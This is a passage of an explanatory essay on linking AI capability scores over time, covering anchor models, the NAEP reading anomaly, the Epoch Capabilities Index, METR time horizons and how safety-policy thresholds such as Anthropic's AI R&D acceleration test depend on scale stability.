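An evaluator should look for a cause before deleting an anchor that a test flags. With a cut-off of 1.645, robust z would flag about one sound anchor in ten by chance, and *Finding Stability* (2022) cites simulations with false-alarm rates of 9% to 12%. For example, the evaluator could compare H's hosted copy with the original weights. If the two differ, the new version of H can stay on the leaderboard as a separate model, and the old version's battles remain valid.

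Deleting anchors can do more damage than keeping them. In *A Cautionary Tale about Item Equating with Fluctuating Samples*, an unusually large share of examinees had failed the exam before. This weaker group made many of the shared anchor questions look unstable, so the psychometrician stopped using the established difficulties for those questions. The scale jumped, and scores from different sittings were no longer comparable.

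Robust methods also need most of the anchors to be stable. *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* (2022) presents a method that needs no trusted anchors in advance but can, in theory, tolerate faults in at most half of the questions. If five of the eight models had moved by 50 points in the same direction, the median would have moved with them, and the three unchanged anchors would have looked faulty.

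### The NAEP reading anomaly

Unchanged anchors can still give a false trend if the conditions around them change. This happened in the 1986 reading test of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks the achievement of American students over time. The results suggested that reading ability had fallen substantially since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds but improved slightly among 13-year-olds (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*).

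No known change in American schools would explain such a pattern. Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, reported that officials had delayed the results by at least four months, and that these seemed to be the first such abnormal results in NAEP's 18 years. When NAEP published the results, it did not compare them with those from earlier years.

The test had changed in several ways. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) lists a new definition of the age groups and a single spring testing period instead of three spread over the school year. The booklets had also changed, so students saw the same reading questions in a different order and among different material. A panel of experts blamed the changes in design and administration, according to Rothman's *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (1988). One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne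 Chall, thought the decline was real.

The 1984 and 1986 data weren't enough to determine whether the 1986 results were genuine, because both the students and the test had changed. Education Week (1990) reports that officials used the 1988 assessment to check. Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick led the analysis, which relied on giving the old and new versions to comparable random groups in the same year.

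Suppose, using invented numbers, that students averaged 250 on the old version in 1984 and 240 on the new version in 1986. In 1988, one random group averaged 249 on the old version and another averaged 241 on the new one, so the new version lowers scores by about 8 points. Adding those points back to the 1986 result gives 248, which reduces the fall since 1984 from 10 points to about 2. This assumes that the new version had the same effect in 1986 as in 1988.

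The full report, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990), traced much of the apparent decline to changes in measurement. NAEP used the same approach when it modernised its long-term test in 2004, giving both the old test, called the bridge, and the modified one, as *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments* describes.

Evaluators of AI models can easily make the 1986 mistake. They may keep the same anchors and prompts but give the models more time, change the system prompt or fail to control the sampling temperature. Each change can help some models more than others, and a link through the anchors would treat the result as a change in the scale.

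### Maintaining a set of anchors

Leaderboard operators can guard against most of these failures by running several open-weight anchors themselves, chosen from different companies and spread over the range of scores. The strongest available models are usually hosted, so the top of the range may also need a few hosted anchors. For instance, Anthropic doesn't plan to retire Claude Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, which leaves time for two annual rounds. By then, an open-weight model may be strong enough to replace it.

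The anchors should change gradually, so that generations overlap. In this schedule, the letters run from the weakest model to the strongest, and two anchors leave and two join each year:

| Year | Anchors |
|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D E F G H |
| 2 | C D E F G H I J |
| 3 | E F G H I J K L |

Six anchors link each year to the next, and four link year 1 directly to year 3. The direct link should agree with the sum of the two yearly links, apart from noise. If it doesn't, an anchor has probably changed, or one of the yearly links is wrong. Anchors E to H appear in all three links, which weakens this check. Such overlaps also make the errors of successive links correlated, and Robitzsch's formulas for chains allow for this.

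A new judge should overlap with the old one. Before the old judge disappears, both should judge the same pairs of answers, as in the 1988 NAEP study, so that any difference in their judgments comes from the judges themselves. Doing this with 60 days' notice requires stored answers and a procedure that is ready to run. The leaderboard also shouldn't replace the judge and many anchors in the same round, because it couldn't then separate the effects of the two changes.

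Finally, the leaderboard should publish its link error. Suppose the anchors' shifts have a standard deviation of 10 points. With six anchors, the link error is then 4.1 points for each yearly link, or 8.2 over four years if the errors are independent. If two models each have a standard error of 5, the difference between them has a standard error of 7 when they appear in the same year and 11 when they are four years apart.

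PISA also uses its link error to account for changes in method. From 2015 it tested mainly on computers and stopped counting unanswered questions at the end of the test as wrong. The OECD included the added uncertainty in comparisons over time instead of recalculating past results. The Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* confirms that these comparisons still allow for linking error.

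A single published figure is enough for comparing two scores, but not for calculations across the whole scale. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) therefore repeats the link for many plausible sets of question parameters. It applies each conversion to all the questions in that set, so the spread of the final values includes the uncertainty of the link. A leaderboard could do the same by resampling its votes, refitting both periods and recalculating the link each time. It should also resample whole anchors, because resampling votes alone would miss the disagreement between anchors. Publishing each anchor's shift along with the scores would let others repeat the calculation with the anchors they trust.

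## Linking models through shared tasks instead of through each other

A mathematics problem has a correct answer, so an evaluator can mark one model's solution without looking at another's. Evaluators can then link old and new models through the problems that both attempted, as exam boards link two groups of students through shared questions. This still works after an owner withdraws an anchor model, because the model's past results stay valid and evaluators can test new models on the same problems without running it.

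Comparing models over a long period requires a chain of benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme) that overlap in difficulty, because no single benchmark can link models for long. Early chatbots would score close to zero on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, while recent models would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning.

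### How overlapping results become one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fit such a chain with one equation. They work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and at Google DeepMind. The score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b its slope. This is the two-parameter model from educational testing, except that the score is an average over a whole benchmark instead of the answer to one question. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should again score 50%.

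Three models and two benchmarks are enough to show how the pieces join:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 62% | not tested |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | not tested | 73% |

With the easy benchmark's difficulty set to 0 and its slope to 1, Old's 62% puts it at 0.5 and Middle's 88% puts it at 2. If the hard benchmark also has a slope of 1, Middle's 27% puts it one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, which must therefore be 3. New's 73% puts it one unit above that difficulty, at 4. New therefore leads Old by 3.5 units, although they have no benchmark in common.

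With a slope of 2, the hard benchmark's difficulty would be 2.5 and New would be at 3, only 2.5 units ahead of Old. Middle's results alone don't show which slope is right, but we can find out by testing a second model on both benchmarks. A model with a capability of 1, for example, should score 12% on the hard benchmark if the benchmark's slope is 1 and 5% if it is 2.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They estimated all model capabilities and all benchmark difficulties and slopes together, which makes the method a form of concurrent calibration. The fit uses least squares with a small penalty on large values. To fix the origin and unit of the scale, they set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The fit doesn't use release dates or training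 compute, so it doesn't force newer models to score higher.

On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

### How well one number predicts the scores

The order of the models broadly matched users' experience, but this is a weak test because most methods would put GPT-5 above GPT-4. Predicting individual scores is a stronger test. For benchmarks with more than 25 results, the statistical model explained 71% of the variation on average, and for those with more than 40 it explained 81%.

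Some of the errors had a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored below their predictions and Gemini models scored above theirs. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of almost the same data, in which a second dimension, which he called "Claudiness", captured strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

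The third check used time horizons, a measure from the research non-profit METR that expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models with known horizons and tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, explained 75% on its own, and the median across 18 single benchmarks was 62%. The resulting formula, in minutes, is

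time horizon = exp(3.69 C − 4.58).

This gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5. The agreement is encouraging, but both measures rise with release date, so they would correlate strongly even if they were otherwise unrelated.

### Testing for an acceleration

A long series of scores on one scale could reveal whether progress has sped up. To test this, Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark results in which the models' rate of improvement suddenly doubled. They fitted two straight lines with a break between them and reported an acceleration when the second was steep enough relative to the first. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months if all models accelerated. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long.

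The method also often detected accelerations in simulations where progress was steady, with a false-positive rate that averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%. At the average rate, if one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method always detected it, only about 23% of its detections would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations, which then need other evidence to confirm them.

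On the real data, the best-fitting break fell in spring 2024. The rate of progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just short of the preset threshold of 2. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* later found an acceleration in three metrics that concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can train models on the results. It found no similar change on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that models take without external tools, but with only a year of earlier data it could have missed one.

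### Pinning two models

The public Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, uses the same equation with friendlier numbers. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 at medium reasoning to 150, so

ECI = 130 + 20 (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet).

Artificial Analysis fixes one model's score, which sets only the origin of the scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) fixes two, which also sets the unit, since one ECI point is one twentieth of the gap between them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a "rough plan" to keep both values as benchmarks are added, although Epoch's current FAQ leaves open the possibility of changing them. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record ECI score of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169.

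The size of the unit can change, because new data can change the measured gap between the two pinned models. Suppose Sonnet, pinned at 130, has a raw capability of 1.80, and GPT-5, pinned at 150, has 2.60. A later model at 3.56 then scores 174, and an older one at 1.40 scores 120. If Epoch adds coding benchmarks on which Sonnet does unusually well, Sonnet's raw capability might rise to 1.84 while the other three stay the same. The later model's score would then rise to 175.3 and the older one's would fall to 118.4. Sonnet and GPT-5 would still score 130 and 150, so a reader who checked only those two wouldn't notice the change.

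### The Bayesian revision

In early November 2026 Epoch replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. The curve is the same, but Epoch AI now models the noise around it. If a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of σ_b when the expected score is 50%, the standard deviation at an expected score of μ is

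2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ)).

A benchmark with 10 points of noise at an expected score of 50% has 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. Noisier benchmarks count for less, and each benchmark's noise is estimated from the data. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get a rating, so one that has only scored above 90% on easy tests does not qualify.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the new fit shifted the published scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average, and that none of the leading models changed notably. The new fit improves the uncertainty estimates. The Rosetta Stone paper's error bars showed how far a capability could move before the fit got 5% worse, which isn't a probability. The new fit gives a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable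 5.1.

These ranges are relative to the two pinned models, which have no uncertainty because Epoch rescales every plausible solution to put them at exactly 130 and 150. This rescaling transfers their uncertainty to the other models' scores. If the gap between the pinned models is uncertain by 5%, a model 44 points above Sonnet is uncertain by 2.2 points from that cause alone.

The new noise model cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch clips them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that this choice affects the results. It could do so because small differences between scores near 100% correspond to large differences in ECI. On the puzzle test ARC-AGI, which Epoch gives a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% corresponds to an ECI of 178 and a score of 99% to 167. A model's other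 results pull the estimate back towards its usual level, but a perfect score shows only that the test was too easy for the model, and the exact value used in its place comes from the clipping rule.

### What still depends on the models and the benchmarks

Task-based scores avoid the main weakness of centred Elo ratings, since adding a strong model doesn't lower the other models' scores. They are still fitted jointly, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a model's score may shift slightly when data from other models and benchmarks is added.

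Difficulty is the least certain estimate for new benchmarks. When almost every model scores close to zero, the results lie on the flat end of the curve and give little information about how much better a model would have to be to reach 50%. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the hardest tests for this reason. The first model to do well on such a test may then get too high a capability score until more capable models have taken it.

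The choice of benchmarks matters more. The ECI now draws on 41 benchmarks, and a different 41 would give different distances between models. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves nearly doubles its weight, although the questions are the same, because the fit uses average scores instead of individual answers. Methods that audit benchmarks question by question, such as Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, could help, but many benchmarks don't publish models' answers to individual questions. Developers can also train towards popular benchmarks, and the index then overstates their models' ability.

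*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much the spacing between models' scores can change while their order barely changes. Zhu used a similar capability scale to track the price of AI services at constant quality and found that it fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination (models may have seen the answers in training) barely changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998, but moved the price trend by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of the original figure.

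### Four axes and human test-takers

Once people are added to the index, no single ordering of ability can fit all the results. Most people score nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the reverse.

A four-axis extension of the ECI, from summer 2026, gives each test-taker k = 1 to 4 separate abilities θ_k. The expected score on benchmark b follows

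σ(a_b1 θ_1 + a_b2 θ_2 + a_b3 θ_3 + a_b4 θ_4 − d_b),

with an adjustment for lucky guesses. The weights a_b show how much each ability counts on that benchmark, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The test-takers include nine levels of human ability, from an average person to a committee of experts. Judging by the benchmarks that define them, the axes correspond to abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests.

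This version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-axis fit. It places the best models above every human level on scientific knowledge, but between average people and experts on abstract reasoning. It places people above the models on the older tests, but this means little because nobody has run the tests that define that axis on a leading model since mid-2024.

The extra axes make scores much harder to compare over time. Only 6% of the pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a result, and without further assumptions, repeated fits produced different sets of axes. The analysts had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis and that a new release usually improves on its predecessor. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human levels much lower on practical tasks. An evaluator would have to link the origin and unit of four scales, check that each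 axis still measures the same thing, and choose weights before reporting one number.

### Whether equal gaps mean equal progress

Epoch AI calls the ECI scale linear, meaning that going from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Critics reply that capability has no natural interval scale, which is a scale where equal differences represent equal amounts, as with temperature in degrees Celsius. A student who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test did better than one who scores 4, but it doesn't follow that the first is 50% better at mathematics.

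The mathematics supports the critics. Replace each capability C with λ = e^C and each difficulty D with κ = e^D. Then

σ(α(C − D)) = λ^α / (λ^α + κ^α),

so both versions predict exactly the same benchmark scores. If C rises by a steady 0.55 a year, λ grows by 73% a year. The same results therefore show linear progress on one scale and exponential progress on the other, and no further testing can decide between them.

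The choice of curve isn't completely free, because the ECI assumes one shape for all benchmarks, stretched and shifted to fit each, and benchmark scores can visibly fail to fit that shape. Other reasonable shapes would probably change individual models' scores without changing the broad trend. Epoch also claims less than its critics sometimes suggest, since it warns that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

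A harder problem is that developers design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If new benchmarks covered ever narrower ranges of ability, steady progress could look faster than it was, and this effect can be separated from a real acceleration only by assuming a common curve. An acceleration that appears in both the ECI and time horizons could then be an artefact of how people build tests. Defenders answer that harder work may require more reasoning, so changes in what benchmarks measure could reflect changes in what matters. I know of no experiment that settles this.

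The objection is a smaller problem than it seems for comparing scores two years apart. Stretching the whole scale moves all models with the same score to the same new score, so models that were tied stay tied. The objection does mean that a 10-point gap can't be read as the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. The curve also still matters when building the link, because the fit has to convert percentages into distances before it can chain them.

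### A unit taken from human work

METR avoids arbitrary units by measuring tasks in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR had software professionals attempt each task, usually about four times, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks in the later, larger suite it had to rely on an expert's figure instead. It then fitted

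log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

to each model's results, where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes. The horizon is the t at which p is 50%, or 2^(α/β). With β = 0.6, a model with a horizon of one hour would complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour ones.

METR originally fitted each model separately, so adding a new model couldn't change an old one's horizon, but changing the tasks could. When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite, it re-estimated 14 of 33 models, and the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals. It skipped others partly because they were no longer available. The suites are strongly linked by the standards of exam boards, since 155 tasks appear in both the old set of 170 and the new set of 228, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026).

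The human times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Multiplying all horizons by the same factor shifts them equally on a logarithmic scale, so the trend doesn't change. However, METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the trend.

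In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) question the assumption in METR's formula that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, they replaced the logarithm of human time, log₂ t, with a flexible rising curve f(log₂ t) that all models share, and estimated each task's difficulty with item response theory. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

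Suppose difficulty rises by only 0.3 units over the flat stretch, instead of the 3.9 units implied by METR's line. A 0.3-unit improvement could then lengthen a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30. Elsewhere on the line, the same improvement would lengthen a horizon by 23%.

Their models scored better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy, and most of the improvement was for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. After rescaling, the abilities their model estimated nearly coincide with the horizons from the straight-line fit, so METR's chart may have been plotting something close to an ECI-like ability, labeled in hours and minutes. Since f bends once within METR's present tasks, it may not be straight beyond 30 hours, where those tasks end.

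METR has since gone beyond that range in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Progress continued on tasks that a program can check, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. As well as time horizons, Kinniment and colleagues model an index they call MCI and describe the method in an appendix. Human times for the longest tasks are increasingly estimates, so human time is least reliable as a unit for the best models.

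### Converting a pairwise rating

Converting an Arena rating into an ECI score or a time horizon would be convenient, but even converting between the latter two, which are both based on tasks, is risky. When the ECI launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Claude Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, which would make its horizon about 28 times as long, or some 84 hours if GPT-5's is three hours. The tasks used to establish the relationship were all much shorter than that.

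Pairwise results can enter a task-based fit in principle. Epoch leaves out Elo-style scores because the ECI accepts only results between 0 and 1, but a win rate against a fixed set of stored answers is such a result. If a rating R rises in a straight line with capability, R = a + gC, then the chance of beating a fixed opponent is

σ((g/174)(C − D)),

where D is the capability at which a model wins half the time. That is the benchmark equation with a slope of g/174. At least one unofficial refit of the ECI has included GDPval-AA, the pairwise test of professional tasks.

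If one ECI point were worth four rating points, the slope would be 0.023, compared with 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model would have to gain about 120 ECI points to raise its win rate from 20% to 80%, which is more than five times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A benchmark with such a shallow slope would add little information about most models.

The other option is a conversion table built from models that have both scores. It would be a concordance, like the tables between the SAT and the ACT, because the two scales don't meet the requirements for equating. Arena ratings depend on which answers voters prefer to prompts they chose themselves, while ECI scores depend on correct answers to set tasks. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, training on Arena data produced a 200-point gain but hardly improved the model's general knowledge. At four rating points to one ECI point, a conversion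 table would have turned that gain into 50 ECI points.

The table would also depend on which models went into it. Suppose that, at the same ECI, models built for conversation rate 40 points higher than models built for coding. A table based on equal numbers of each would be wrong by 20 rating points for both kinds. That equals 5 ECI points, as large as Claude Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra. If most of next year's models were built for coding, a new table would give different conversions even if neither scale had changed. An evaluator who wants to predict a missing ECI score should use projection instead.

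A concordance also carries over any drift in the ratings. In the earlier example with three frozen models, the pairwise scale shifted by 67 points between two periods. Converting the second period's ratings with the first period's table would make every model look about 17 ECI points weaker. Building a new table each year would absorb the shift, but the converted scores' comparability over time would then depend entirely on the benchmarks.

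## What a capability threshold needs from the scale

Safety policies use capability thresholds to specify when a model requires new safeguards or a new decision. Companies and regulators word these rules differently, and the wording determines which parts of the scale must stay fixed.

Some rules set the threshold at a fixed score. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a score above 0.80 on either of two long virology tasks counts as a notable capability. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94, and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.79 and 0.91. A fixed threshold keeps its meaning only if the scale's origin and unit both stay the same. Anthropic kept them the same by leaving the tasks unchanged, which works until every new model passes them.

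Other rules set a threshold for the rate of progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rules for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, roughly by compressing two years of progress into one. To measure such a rate, the scale needs a stable unit, but its zero point doesn't matter because adding 100 points to every score doesn't change the yearly gain.

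A rule can also compare a new model with another current one. Anthropic must publish a new discussion of the risks whenever it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI excuses companies from some outside testing if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already fully assessed. An evaluator can test both models in the same week with the same prompts and judges, so the scale's origin and unit don't have to match those of earlier years.

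Comparison rules can miss gradual gains if the reference model changes with each release. Suppose a company skips full testing whenever a release is within 10 points of the one before. After ten releases, its models could be 100 points stronger without a single full test. Comparing each release with the last fully tested model prevents this, but that model must then stay available, like any other anchor.

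None of these thresholds is a pairwise rating, and no major developer appears to have published one that is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two pairwise tests, GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, as measures of general capability, in a different chapter from the risk thresholds. Anthropic's test for acceleration is the closest thing to a threshold on a linked scale.

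### Anthropic's acceleration test

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI), its own version of the public ECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Anthropic fits them all together, but only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal results to the public ones, so it warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. With so few connections, one faulty result could shift the scores of Anthropic's models relative to everyone else's.

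To test for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines with a break between them, as Ho and colleagues did, to the scores of those of its models that set a new record. The result is

slope ratio = (points gained per year after the break) / (points gained per year before it).

Anthropic placed the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The range is wide because few models come after the break. With the latest break, the second line depends on two models. If they were two months apart and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the slope would have a standard error of 17 points a year, which is more than Anthropic's models had been gaining annually.

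Anthropic also refitted the index without some groups of benchmarks and models. The upward bend remained, but its size varied considerably. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score was especially uncertain.

A ratio above 2 would not have been enough to cross the threshold, because Anthropic's rule concerns acceleration caused by AI, and hiring, better tools or more computing power can also speed up progress. Anthropic therefore uses the slope ratio mainly to rule out acceleration caused by AI. If overall progress hasn't sped up, AI can't have sped it up, but if it has, someone still needs to determine the cause.

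Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, mainly because staff who used it every day didn't think it was close to replacing researchers. It also gave four reasons for not attributing the bend to AI. Through interviews with the people involved, Anthropic traced the gains it could identify to human research. It calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it is least able to share.

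Another reason was that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects work done with earlier models, so it can't show how much Mythos Preview itself will speed up research. This is correct, but it makes the test a poor early warning. By the time the effect shows up in the next models, the company will have been using the model that caused it for months.

Anthropic also surveyed its technical staff, who estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. But research also needs computing power to test ideas, and Anthropic estimated that overall progress sped up by less than a factor of 2. On its figures, doubling the rate of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold.

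Finally, staff had credited the model with several major research contributions in its first weeks. Anthropic followed up on these claims and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than or different from what staff had first thought.

The case relies heavily on staff judgement, which outsiders had reason to question. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, on an earlier model, and agreed with its conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. Among other things, METR criticised a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than for any earlier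 model.

### What a slope ratio can survive

A slope ratio has one real advantage over a fixed level. If every score S becomes AS + B, both slopes are multiplied by A, and

(A × later slope) / (A × earlier slope) = later slope / earlier slope.

So the ratio doesn't depend on where the scale's zero lies or on how large a point is, as long as both stay the same for the whole period. If the unit changes at the breakpoint, the ratio changes too. Suppose models steadily gain 15 points a year, but after the break the same improvement counts for 1.3 times as many points. The later slope is then 19.5 points a year and the ratio is 1.3, although progress hasn't accelerated. With the same change of unit, a true ratio of 1.5 would come out as 1.95.

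The earlier example with three models and two benchmarks shows how this can happen in an index like the AECI. Old scored 0.5 and Middle scored 2. New scored 4 if the hard benchmark had a slope of 1, and 3 if it had a slope of 2. If the models came out a year apart, scores rose by 1.5 units in the first year and by either 2 or 1 in the second. The slope ratio is 1.33 or 0.67, so the same test results can imply either an acceleration or a slowdown, depending on the hard benchmark's slope.

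Anthropic reruns the whole fit whenever it updates the data, so scores for old and new models always come from the same fit. This doesn't guarantee that a one-point difference means the same at the top of the scale as lower down. That depends on having enough hard benchmarks whose slopes are well estimated, and in April Anthropic had few.

### A single jump or a faster pace

In September 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 an AECI of 161.98, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. Claude Opus 5 had 160.73 and Claude Mythos 5 had 159.46. The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, which sets the origin. The public ECI also fixes GPT-5's score to set the unit, but Anthropic doesn't explain what sets the unit of the AECI. Each update reruns the fit and slightly shifts older models' scores, so subtracting a score published in April from one published in September would mix real progress with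 that shift.

Even the wide interval for Mythos 5.1 may be too narrow. Anthropic calculates it by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two of these samples share most of their benchmarks, so for a simple average, their results vary only half as much as results from entirely new sets of benchmarks would. A fixed threshold at 165 would fall inside even the current interval, so nobody could say with confidence which side the model was on.

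Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 did not show a further acceleration. It concluded that Mythos Preview had raised the trend line in a one-time jump, and that progress then continued at its old pace.

A single jump can produce the same slope-test result as acceleration. Suppose progress continues at 15 points a year, but a one-time breakthrough adds 6 points halfway through the last year. A straight line fitted to five evenly spaced models from that year, the last three of which benefit from the breakthrough, has a slope of 22 points a year. The slope ratio is then about 1.5, even though the underlying pace never changed. Distinguishing the two explanations requires more models from after the jump.

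### METR's estimate

METR soon had more models, including unreleased ones. Its staff spent eleven weeks from mid-August reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

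EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports an AECI slope ratio of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. If the uncertainty is roughly normal on a log scale, the interval implies a little under a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. That estimate covers only statistical error, not the disagreement between methods.

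The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

The two explanations affect the threshold differently. If the recent pace is 29 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier pace of about 15 points a year, and a ratio of 1.4 implies about 21. If the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, the lower ratio is closer to the truth. If other companies had tuned their models to the benchmarks, their past scores would exaggerate their progress and make the earlier pace look too fast, so the higher ratio would be the better guide to Anthropic. Choosing between the ratios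 therefore depends on how well the index measured old models, which is a question about linking.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by the old pace, but the unreleased models do not. A jump and a faster pace can both be real, however. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with both and found that the data fit well with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the faster pace ten weeks later raised the ratio to 1.69. These are quick refits by one commenter, but they show that much of the gap between the ratio and 2 can depend on how the analyst draws the lines.

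The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the ratio. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. But METR had no decisive evidence about AI's share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

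In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, still active), the blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic's acceleration may come from the same change in training methods that sped up OpenAI earlier. In the public ECI, each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. The public data are sparse, and the timing alone can't rule out a contribution from AI.

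### When the wording decides

Suppose that METR's central figures are correct. Progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9. AI alone then raises the pace to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

times the earlier rate. A rule that requires AI alone to double the pace would not be met until overall progress was 2.25 times as fast. A rule that requires overall progress to double, with AI as a plausible cause, would be met at 2.

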